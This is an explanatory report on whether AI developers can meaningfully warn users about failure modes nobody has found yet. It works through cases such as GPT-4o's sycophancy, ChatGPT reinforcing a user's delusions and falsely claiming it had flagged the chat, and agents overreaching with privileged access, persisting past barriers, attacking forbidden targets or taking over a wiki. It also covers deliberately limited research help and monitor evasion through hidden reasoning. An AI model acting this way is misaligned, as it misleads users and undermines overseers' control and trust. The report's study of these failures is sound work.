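# Can AI developers meaningfully warn users about failures nobody has found yet?

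## What is an undiscovered failure mode, and what should a warning do?

Companies that release AI models publish warnings with them. Some run to more than a hundred pages and report the developer's tests in detail, while others are one line under a chat box. Users and researchers still find new failures after a model's release. It is an open question whether a developer can tell people anything useful about failures nobody has found yet, and whether people act differently when they have that information.

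Suppose a woman wants to sell a lamp on an online marketplace and asks a chatbot what the site charges. The reply gives a commission rate, a payment fee and a worked example. A general notice under the text box warns that the chatbot can make mistakes. She can use those figures to set her price, or spend a few minutes checking the fees on the marketplace's own site. The notice does little to help her choose, because it appears under every answer, right or wrong.

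She probably knew it already. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2 per cent said it never does. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, three quarters said they checked results at least some of the time. These are self-reports, so the true share may be lower. Many of those who did not check had sensible reasons, such as that the task was trivial or that checking defeated the purpose of a fast tool. The researchers, who work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, also showed people sample notices. Respondents liked reminders to check results but disliked reminders that AI makes mistakes. Many wanted more information, such as how to check and how often the system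 is wrong, and one asked which categories of answer are more reliable.

### Failure modes and three kinds of ignorance

A failure mode is a repeatable way in which a system goes wrong. A chatbot that misstates one commission rate has made a single error, but one that invents sources whenever people ask for references on obscure subjects has a failure mode, and anyone who knows about it can predict roughly when the chatbot will go wrong. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists several failure modes: fabricated quotes and citations, wrong dates, and overconfident answers to ambiguous questions. Developers know these failure modes well, but they cannot predict which particular answers will be wrong.

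An undiscovered failure mode, by contrast, exists in a released system, but nobody, including the developer, has identified it. The warning "can make mistakes" doesn't distinguish between the two. A wrong fee in the lamp seller's answer would most likely come from a known failure mode, which the developer could have warned her about specifically.

Developers can be ignorant of a failure at release in three ways. The failure may be *unimagined*, meaning nobody thought of it, so nobody looked for it. It may be *untested*, meaning people had thought of it, but the tests before release did not measure it. Or it may be *discounted*, meaning testers noticed something wrong, but the company decided it did not matter enough to delay the release.

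OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows how these can combine. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy (a model's tendency to please the user) for some time, but no test before release tracked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they complained mostly about tone and style, and nobody identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their concerns against good test scores and a favourable response from a small group of trial users, and launched the update.

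So the failure was untested and its symptoms were discounted. It was also partly unimagined, since people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more often than they had a year earlier, and OpenAI had not made that use a primary focus. Examples of purely unimagined failures can come only from hindsight, because anyone who names a failure in advance has already imagined it.

This difference determines what a developer could have told users. Before that launch, OpenAI could have said that it had not tested the update for sycophancy and that some testers had misgivings about how the model behaved. Both statements would have been true and specific, and outsiders had no other way to learn them. A developer could not have written anything comparable about a failure nobody had imagined. When a developer says afterward that nobody could have warned of a problem, that is fully true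 only of these unimagined failures.

### The documents and their readers

A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests, known limits and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, describes evaluations that the company ran before deployment. System cards grew out of the model card, which, according to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, began as a proposal for a short document on a model's details, intended use and evaluation data. System cards are now much longer. Willison's blog post *System Card* puts the joint card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the card for an earlier model. The likely readers are researchers, regulators, journalists and businesses deciding whether to build on the model. Anthropic (2026) condenses its cards into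 summary tables for people with less time.

The timing of these documents matters as much as their length. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer of frontier models (roughly, the most capable ones) to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can fulfil this duty. The document is therefore due when the public has had the least chance to find anything wrong with the model.

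A usage policy sets out the developer's rules on what users, and businesses that build products on a model, may and may not do with it. It can limit the harm from failures, including undiscovered ones, by keeping the model out of settings where any failure would have serious consequences. It differs from the terms of service, the contract in which a provider limits its own liability. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), an analysis of such contracts, quotes terms that leave use entirely at the user's own risk.

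A blanket disclaimer warns that errors are possible, in the same words for every answer and every task. Microsoft's *Hugging Chat*, a page of design examples, shows one from February 2024: "Generated content may be inaccurate or false". Of the three documents, the disclaimer contains the least information, but it is the only one the lamp seller is likely to have in front of her when she decides whether to check.

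### The parts of a warning

Human factors researchers have studied warnings on chemicals, machines and medicines for decades, and they broadly agree on what a good one contains. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, list four components: a signal word that attracts attention and indicates the level of hazard, an identification of the hazard, an explanation of the consequences, and directions for avoiding the hazard. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) asks for much the same in Z535.4, its standard for product safety labels, which also defines the signal words. DANGER marks a hazard that will cause death or serious injury if people do not avoid it, WARNING marks one that could, and CAUTION marks one that could cause minor or moderate injury.

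Explicit wording matters too. Wogalter and colleagues contrast "Severe lung injury can result" with the vaguer "You could be injured". They cite studies that link explicit warnings to better understanding of the hazard, stronger intentions to act cautiously and more use of protective equipment.

A well-worded warning still has to affect what a person does. The usual account of how it does so is the Communication-Human Information Processing model, or C-HIP, which Wogalter developed with others. *Preface to the Special Issue*, by Mayhorn and Wogalter, describes a version in which a message passes from a source through a channel to a receiver. The receiver must then notice it and keep attending to it, understand and remember it, reconcile it with existing beliefs, and feel motivated to act. A block at any stage can stop the process. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety,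 adds that the person must be physically able to comply.

Blanket disclaimers can fail at several of these stages. Wogalter and colleagues report that people become less likely to notice a warning the more often they meet it. People also often doubt warnings because they suspect that fear of litigation produced them, according to *Why Warnings Fail* (2004), an article in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety. Users who have seen a provider's terms of service have some reason to suspect this.

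These are design faults, and better design might fix them. With an undiscovered failure mode, however, the developer does not know what the warning should say. If nobody has imagined the failure, the developer cannot identify the hazard or explain its specific consequences. The developer also has no basis for choosing between CAUTION and DANGER, because nobody knows how bad the failure would be.

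A warning about an undiscovered failure can still give some directions for avoiding harm. "Check important facts against another source" is sound advice against many kinds of wrong answer, whatever caused them. But even the most general advice depends on a guess about what kind of failure will occur. Checking facts helps only if the failure is a false statement that the user can check. If a sycophantic model encourages someone to quit a job on impulse, they may find no false statement to look up.

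A developer can say more about untested and discounted failures. It can name the hazard and describe what would follow from it, but it doesn't know whether the failure occurs in this model or how often.

One defence of the bare disclaimer is that informing people is only one purpose of a warning. Smith's thesis, *On-product Warnings as Reminders*, sets out two established purposes, to inform people and to reduce harm, and discusses a third, to remind them of what they already know. On this view, the line under the chat box doesn't need to name a hazard, because it works by reminding users of what they know at the right time. That seems a fair account of what the line might do for fabricated citations. It fits undiscovered failures less well, because users have no knowledge of them to recall. At most, the line can remind users in general terms that the system is fallible.

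However, the gap in content does not have to be permanent. In 2024, ANSI published a separate standard for safety messages in electronic media, recognising that a message on a screen can update automatically and vary with the situation. A developer can warn users about a hazard in the chat window the day after someone discovers it, which makers of printed labels cannot do for products already sold.

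### Reliance, and what makes a warning meaningful

Reliance means acting on a system's output, while trust is an attitude. Verification means checking an output against another source before acting on it. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that researchers have tended to assume that people who trust a chatbot more will check it less, but have not directly tested this assumption in everyday chatbot use. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish reliance and verification from scepticism, since a person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without checking it.

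Suppose the lamp seller gets a commission figure of 10 per cent from the chatbot, but the true figure is 15. If she prices the lamp using the 10 per cent, she over-relies, because she acts on wrong output. If the 10 per cent was correct and she ignores it, she under-relies. Appropriate reliance means acting on the output when it is right and not when it is wrong. She can verify the figure by opening the marketplace's fee page, but not by asking the chatbot whether it is sure. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a participant who asked a chatbot about a marketplace's seller fees and then tried to verify the answer with the same chatbot. The reply repeated the fees as current and included a claim that the chatbot had checked the site's official Help Center that day, which it had no way to do.

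A warning needs to do more than make people more cautious. Suppose the seller asks ten questions and gets eight right answers and two wrong ones. If she accepts them all, she over-relies twice. If a warning leads her to discard half of the answers at random, she loses four right answers and avoids one wrong one on average. This halves her over-reliance, but she is better off only if one wrong answer would harm her more than four right ones would help her.

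Verifying is usually better than discarding, but it takes time. If she checks five answers at random, she can expect to catch one error. If she knew that both errors were among her three questions about fees, she could catch both with three checks. Unlike a blanket disclaimer, a specific warning about where or how a system tends to fail could give her that knowledge.

Undiscovered failure modes make it harder to say what counts as appropriate reliance. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research review by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, discusses Fok and Weld's distinction between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. Suppose a person is right 60 per cent of the time on a task and an AI system is right 99.999 per cent of the time. An unsure person who follows the system and meets its rare error has over-relied, judging by the outcome, even though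 the strategy was sensible. Many people misled by an undiscovered failure mode will be in this position, because the system's record gave them good reason to rely on it. A warning can help them only if it changes what they expect from the system, or from some class of its answers, before they act.

A warning is meaningful if users learn something from it that would not be equally true of any product, and if it changes what they do for the better. "Can make mistakes" fails the first condition because it applies just as well to an encyclopaedia or a satnav. A note that the developer did not test for sycophancy would be informative, but on page 90 of a system card it would probably not affect anything the lamp seller does. A warning can also change behaviour for the worse by driving people away from good answers, as in the arithmetic above. Microsoft's researchers raise the possibility that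 measures of this kind could also backfire and increase over-reliance. Experiments are needed to show whether real warnings do any of this. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects.

A warning can meet the demand for distinctive information even if it is true of every chatbot, because the comparison is with any product. The demand is therefore not too strict for new users. Kelley and colleagues allow that new users may need reminding more often than experienced ones that AI makes mistakes, and a newcomer who takes a chatbot for a database would learn something from even the plainest disclaimer. But a warning could also tell them that a fluent, confident answer is no evidence of a correct one, which is true of chatbots in general and false of a pocket calculator's display of a sum. The demand rules out only statements that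 would fit the calculator just as well.

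## How do new failure modes come to light after an AI model is released?

New failures often first come to light through user complaints or outside research. Sometimes the developer later finds that its own staff had already seen signs of the problem. How much the developer could have warned users depends on what those signs were, and they vary widely among the best-documented cases since 2023.

### Two discoveries from 2023

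A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), two researchers on an AI safety training programme, were sorting the token list of OpenAI's GPT models into groups of related entries and kept finding the same few strange strings. Some looked like usernames and others like scraps of computer code. They found little about these strings online, so they asked ChatGPT, which could not repeat them. It repeated one as "distribute". GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, responded to others with evasions, insults or unrelated words spelled out letter by letter.

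They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens on the list. Further checks with ChatGPT left 374 problem tokens, about 133 of which they classed as truly weird. They described the behaviour as a previously undocumented failure mode. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but GPT-3 still showed the problem in its testing interface for developers.

Two years later, Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, pointed to similar tokens in two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By then this kind of failure was publicly known, and developers could check for it simply by asking a model to repeat every token it has.

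The other discovery came from a deliberate experiment. In September 2023, six months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". They taught GPT-3 invented facts, such as that a fictitious person had composed a fictitious piece of music. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model gave the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time but almost never gave the description from the name. Paraphrases and different model sizes did not help.

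GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. This result is more tentative, because the researchers did not know what text GPT-4 had learned from, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold personal information. Two other groups found evidence of the same effect at about the same time. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, later reduced the effect by also training models on reversed text.

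Anyone who asked GPT-4 to name an actor's mother, and then to name that woman's son, could have encountered this failure on the day of release. A general warning that chatbots invent facts would not have prepared them for it. Once researchers had described the pattern, developers could have given users specific advice, such as to paste the relevant text into the conversation, because the models could answer the question in either direction when the fact appeared there.

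### Flattery and delusion in 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, it had concluded from early use and feedback that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full withdrawal on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update proactively because it expected the changes to be subtle, and the release notes contained too little about them. Users therefore had no specific warning about this update.

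OpenAI published two accounts, and the first revealed much less. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days and attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. It also noted that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. It did not mention that expert testers had felt uneasy before the launch. Users learned this only from the second account, on 2 May, when most were already back on the older model.

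According to the second account, the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also used these ratings to help judge its pre-launch trials with users. If people tend to approve of flattering answers, both the training and the trial would have favoured flattery, which may be why the trial looked good when the testers had doubts. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to list known limitations even for small updates.

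Withdrawing the update did not end a related failure. In May 2025, Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in a conversation in which ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered critical flaws in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of transcripts from the conversation. Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

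When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it. ChatGPT replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He then sent OpenAI's support team a detailed account of what was a serious failure. One reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Another was close to a blanket disclaimer, a generic message about hallucination and the need to approach ChatGPT critically.

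This discovery is difficult to date because nobody knows when the first such conversation took place. Harms of this kind have since led to lawsuits. OpenAI had some idea of the risk beforehand. In its account of 2 May, it wrote that it was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made this work part of its pre-deployment checks. A careful reader could have concluded that OpenAI was not testing its models for this sort of harm before release, but few ChatGPT users would have read a post about a withdrawn update so closely.

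### Three cases from 2026

ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, launched on 7 January 2026, according to NDTV (2026). Within weeks, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using it. The first independent safety evaluation appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February, 47 days after the launch. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), doctors at the New York hospital system carried it out by writing 60 patient scenarios and varying each in 16 ways, for example by having someone play down the symptoms. Three physicians decided how urgent each case was, and the team compared their judgement with the chatbot's advice in 960 interactions.

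*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the chatbot did well with textbook emergencies such as stroke, but rated 52 per cent of true emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65 per cent of non-urgent cases as more urgent. In one asthma case it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. Its alerts about suicide risk appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a person described a specific plan. The doctors who tested it had expected some inconsistency in the alerts, but this pattern surprised them. They wrote the scenarios themselves and tested the system at one point in time, so the figures do not measure how often real patients get bad advice.

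In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began to complain that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three faults in quick succession, each caused by a separate change in the software around the models.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long delays were making the program appear frozen. Its tests had indicated slightly less intelligent results at the lower setting. It explained the change in a dialog inside the product and later added notices at start-up, but most users stayed on the lower setting, and Anthropic restored the higher one on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped an update meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug made the program clear it at every later turn as well, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive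 until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had revealed no harm, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3 per cent drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problems and had trouble telling the complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. Some users felt dismissed, and Fortune (2026) quotes one who accused the company of pretending nothing was wrong. Anthropic later thanked users who had sent specific, reproducible examples, which it said had allowed it to find the faults.

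A third case is mostly comic, but OpenAI documented it unusually well. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI reviewed its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times in the model's answers asked colleagues to include it in the review. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

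References to goblins multiplied in GPT-5.4. OpenAI staff eventually traced them to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, but the habit had also spread to responses without it. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the problem as soon as they tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and added an instruction telling it not to mention such creatures. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, people found this instruction after the release and began talking about it, and OpenAI published its explanation the following week.

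### How many of these could a developer have warned about?

There are nine failures, counting the three Claude Code faults separately. The table sorts them by what the developer appears to have known at release. A "yes" in the last column means the developer could have told users something specific and true at the time, even if only that it had not tested for a particular problem.

| Failure | Time from release to discovery | Kind of ignorance | Could the developer have warned? |
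|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeatable tokens | Over two years (GPT-3) | Unimagined | No |
| Reversal curse | About six months (GPT-4) | Unimagined | No |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | Two days | Untested and discounted | Yes |
| Reinforcement of delusions | Unknown | Untested, partly unimagined | Yes, in general terms |
| Wrong urgency in ChatGPT Health | 47 days, to publication | Untested or discounted | Yes |
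| Claude Code: less reasoning | Soon after the change | Discounted | Yes, and Anthropic did |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | About two weeks, to the fix | Unimagined | No |
| Claude Code: short answers | Four days | Untested | Yes |
| Goblins | Within weeks (GPT-5.1) | Unimagined, later discounted | Yes, by GPT-5.5 |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI measured before launch how well ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies, but any doctor would have thought of the question, so "unimagined" does not fit. OpenAI could have published its results or said that it had none. The suicide alerts are harder to classify, because even the researchers had not expected the pattern they found.

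On this count, a more candid developer could have said something specific about six of the nine. That number overstates how much warnings could have helped, because it relies on hindsight. Developers leave many things untested at any launch, and it is easy to pick out the one that mattered afterwards. If OpenAI had listed every untested risk in April 2025, sycophancy might have been one line among hundreds.

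This objection is weaker for sycophancy than for most failures. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and testers had noticed something wrong. A list of behaviours that the company had ruled out but not tested for would have been much shorter. The objection is stronger for delusions. A warning that the company did not test for emotional reliance would have been true, but it would hardly have prepared anyone for a chatbot that spends weeks persuading a man that he must save the world.

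The Claude Code dialog is the only one of these cases where the developer told users about the drawback at the time, and most users did nothing about it. They may have preferred faster answers, or they may not have absorbed the notice. Anthropic had no comparison group, so this case doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Why failures surface late

The simplest reason new failures appear after release is that users have far more conversations with a model than its developer can test. Suppose a failure occurs in one conversation in a million. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. If 500 million people each have one conversation in a week, it will happen about 500 times. But each affected user sees only one odd answer, so somebody has to connect these cases to recognise the failure.

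A test with one question and one answer also cannot reproduce what happened to Brooks over several weeks. OpenAI had built a model to work on tasks for long periods, but paused it after incidents during internal use and turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It concluded that tests are most useful when they match the length and mix of tasks in real use. However, a developer can only know that mix once people are using the product.

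New tools give a model more ways to fail. Once a chatbot can operate a browser, it can wrongly submit a form as well as give bad advice about one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world effects.

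Developers' staff also differ from many of their users. The Claude Code bug affected only people who came back to a session after more than an hour, and Anthropic's employees often used a different version from the public one. Anthropic has since said that more employees will use the public version. But changes like this would not put a developer's testers in the position of a frightened patient or somebody losing touch with reality.

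Finally, a product can change while its name stays the same. In the year before the sycophancy episode, OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. In Claude Code, Anthropic changed the software around Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 while users were still working with those models. The system cards for both models described tests that Anthropic ran before those changes. Outside evaluations also go out of date when products change, as the doctors who tested ChatGPT Health acknowledge.

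### What the record leaves out

These cases include only failures that somebody noticed. Nobody knows how many failure modes exist in released models, so nobody can say what share developers miss or how long a typical one stays hidden. There appears to be no systematic count of failures found after release, nor any figures for how long they usually take to find, although researchers have measured such delays for the side effects of drugs.

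The gap probably distorts the six-in-nine figure too. People find a failure sooner if they already suspect it, so a list of discovered failures probably overrepresents those that someone had thought of. Undiscovered failures are less likely to have been imagined, so specific warnings would cover a smaller share of them. Discovery also depends on how noticeable a failure is, and slightly worse medical advice is harder to spot and count than a goblin.

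Better searching could reduce this bias. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models to search conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. Users seemed unable to notice some of the problems. Sheahan gives no estimate of how common such failures are. She also found that older models were worse at this kind of review, so a future rise in known failures might reflect better detection rather than worse products.

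The public record of failures also depends on what companies choose to disclose. In September 2026 outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The company said the field lacked standards for when and how to report such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Less than two weeks later it introduced a framework for reporting them and disclosed six more, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

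In July, Anthropic revealed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* illustrates how much searching a thorough review can take. These events happened in testing, so they do not count as failures in released products, but they indicate that a company may hold evidence of a failure for some time before it looks for it or tells anyone.

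Users' complaints can be hard to interpret even when a company responds to them. In June 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a passage in the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which said that Anthropic had deliberately made the model less effective at helping people develop frontier AI models. The company backed down after researchers and developers accused it of secret sabotage, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). In November, users again complained that Claude was undermining their machine learning research. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it does not degrade such answers when the model is running, but that it had limited some research skills when training Fable 5.2. A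 researcher who gets poor help from Claude therefore has no reliable way to tell an undiscovered failure from a limit Anthropic imposed on purpose.

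## What do system cards, usage policies and disclaimers say about unknown failures?

Before launching its sycophantic model, OpenAI could have told users that it had not tested for a problem its own testers had partly noticed. Developers now make some admissions of this kind, mostly in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains several. The company published it on 3 September with a model that can chat, write software and operate a computer. Developers' statements about limits fall into five types: known failures, measured failure rates, areas the developer did not test, doubts about the tests themselves, and blanket disclaimers.

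A meaningful statement must be distinctive and improve what users do. The wording alone shows whether a statement gives users anything to do, but not whether they will do it. For this report, the statement must also be relevant to failures nobody has found.

### Five types of statement

OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' programming tasks with Astra to look for misbehaviour. It reports that the model "still sometimes overreaches during engineering tasks", for example by using privileged access without clear approval. This warning is specific enough for a programmer to act on, by withholding passwords and checking the permissions of anything the model builds. It describes a failure OpenAI has already found, but restricting the model's access also limits the damage it can do through failures nobody has found yet.

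A measured failure rate looks more informative, but it doesn't tell a company how often to expect the failure in its own work. OpenAI tested what Astra does when it meets a barrier during office work, such as an access-denied error. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked for a way round the barrier in 64 per cent of trials at the highest reasoning setting. For Astra, "unwanted persistence appeared in only 19%". This shows a company that an error message will not reliably stop the model. If 20 of the company's 1,000 tasks met a barrier and the test rate carried over, Astra would try to get round about four. But the company probably doesn't know how many of its tasks will meet one, and OpenAI notes that the test mostly covered low-stakes situations and ran without the product's other safeguards.

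Rates of factual error would matter more to the lamp seller. OpenAI measured these on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a mistake, and it cautions that this selection should make the rates much higher than in ordinary use. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the seller can learn that the new model is better than the old one, but not how often it gets fees wrong. Many people in Kelley and colleagues' survey wanted that kind of figure. The test also mostly shows whether old mistakes persist, which limits what it can reveal about undiscovered failures.

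Codex can run several AI agents for one user at the same time. The card's most useful admission is that none of OpenAI's published measurements capture how readily these agents communicate with one another, "a behavior we noticed in internal testing". OpenAI could have given users a similar warning about sycophancy in April 2025. The warning is specific to this product, and a cautious programmer could respond by keeping agents on separate machines. It doesn't cover a failure nobody has imagined, because OpenAI's staff had already seen the behaviour, but users can learn from it that nobody has published how common the behaviour is or what harm it might do.

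Developers' doubts about their tests come closest to covering failures that nobody has imagined. After reporting how well Astra obeys restrictions, OpenAI adds that seeing no failures "does not establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings". This general caveat would be true of any tested product, including a car that has passed its crash tests. OpenAI also gives more specific reasons for doubt, such as the narrowness of particular tests and signs that models can recognise when someone is evaluating them. A business can learn from those reasons which conclusions to avoid, but not what might go wrong.

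Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a model card from September 2026, includes a typical blanket disclaimer that the model "may exhibit some of the general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations". (Foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many uses.) The disclaimer could apply to almost any chatbot, and it names a known failure mode without indicating when to expect it.

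Google DeepMind gives a better warning in the same passage when it says that the model's knowledge extends to March 2026 in some domains but may stop at January 2025 in others. The lamp seller could conclude that she should check any fee that might have changed since January 2025. The passage does not list the affected domains, so she would have to treat every subject as potentially out of date.

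These examples suggest that users can do more about a failure when the developer describes it precisely, but a precise description usually requires that somebody has already found the failure. So the statements that cover the most unknown failures give users the least practical help.

Developers can soften the trade-off by describing where failures are likely without describing the failures themselves. In its documentation for business customers, Google Cloud says Gemini's limitations "include (but aren't limited to)" those it lists. The list begins with edge cases, unusual situations that are not well represented in the training data, where the model may be overconfident or misread the context. Users can't inspect the training data, but they can often tell that a question is unusual. For example, someone asking about the fees on a small regional marketplace has more reason to check the answer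 than someone asking about a famous one.

A warning that a model is less reliable in unusual cases covers undiscovered failures. It also tells users something distinctive about AI, since a calculator does not become less reliable when the sum is rare. The record of past failures supports the warning only partly. ChatGPT Health did well with textbook emergencies and much worse across the wider set of cases, which fits the warning. But the sycophantic GPT-4o update flattered people in ordinary conversations, and the reversal curse affected questions about celebrities, so a user who checked only unusual answers would have missed both.

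A developer can also report its uncertainty as an overall judgement. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the risk from misaligned behaviour (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low rather than very low. It attributed the change to increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents. Such a judgement can reflect possible undiscovered failures, because a company can raise its estimate of risk without knowing what the next failure will be. But a customer would find it hard to use "low rather than very low" to decide which tasks to give the model.

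### The same evidence in a launch post

OpenAI's doubts about its tests are much less visible in its publicity. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target that they were not supposed to attack in the surrounding software. It designed the test after similar exercises led to an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of trials, while Astra never attacked it.

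In the system card, OpenAI stresses that this zero comes from two planted targets in unusually hard exercises and provides limited evidence about other tasks. But OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses a zero from what appears to be the same test to support the claim that "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". The post gives the older model's rate as 48 per cent rather than 55.4.

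The two statements are compatible. A fall from about half to zero is some reason for greater confidence, and the post says only that this is "one way" OpenAI tests the model. But a customer who reads only the post sees the reassurance and not its limits. Even someone who read the card on the day of release would have seen a less complete discussion of those limits, because OpenAI expanded it six days later. On 22 September, OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests it had misconfigured.

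The card is not always so careful about what a clean result means. In its opening summary, OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and takes this as a sign that the risk of the model evading its monitors "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". OpenAI is inferring this from not having observed a failure, which it warns against elsewhere in the card. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls several of the card's claims unjustified, including those about hidden reasoning. OpenAI's wording is cautious, but readers who stop at the summary will see the inference without the warning.

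Marketing and contracts can differ even more. On its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic tells customers that the model "questions and verifies its own work" and keeps itself honest on long projects. The risks it describes there are of misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, and it refers readers to the system card for the model's safety results. Terms of service, by contrast, can leave use entirely at the user's own risk.

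A company can sincerely believe that its product checks its own work and, without strict contradiction, refuse to pay when the checking fails. But customers who believe the marketing have a reason to verify less, and terms like these make them bear the cost of any failure that verification would have caught. Undiscovered failures make the problem worse because neither party can estimate that cost when they agree to the terms.

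### What a restriction implies

Usage policies rarely describe failures, but they can show where a developer lacks confidence in its model. In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies barred people from using its services to provide tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A reader could infer that OpenAI did not want anyone to depend on the model alone for such advice. That caution applies to undiscovered failures too, because the rule holds whatever the model gets wrong.

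However, a ban doesn't always mean the model is unreliable. OpenAI may have wanted to respect licensing laws or protect itself from lawsuits. Anthropic says it restricts help with parts of biology and cybersecurity because Fable 5.2 is capable enough in these fields for criminals to misuse it, so many such questions go to less capable models instead.

Policies can also conflict with products. Less than three months after publishing that rule on medical advice, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. The service can help people understand health information without breaking the rule, which bars tailored advice unless a professional is involved. But a patient describing symptoms to it would struggle to tell general information from tailored advice, and offering a dedicated health product suggests that the company trusts its model with health questions.

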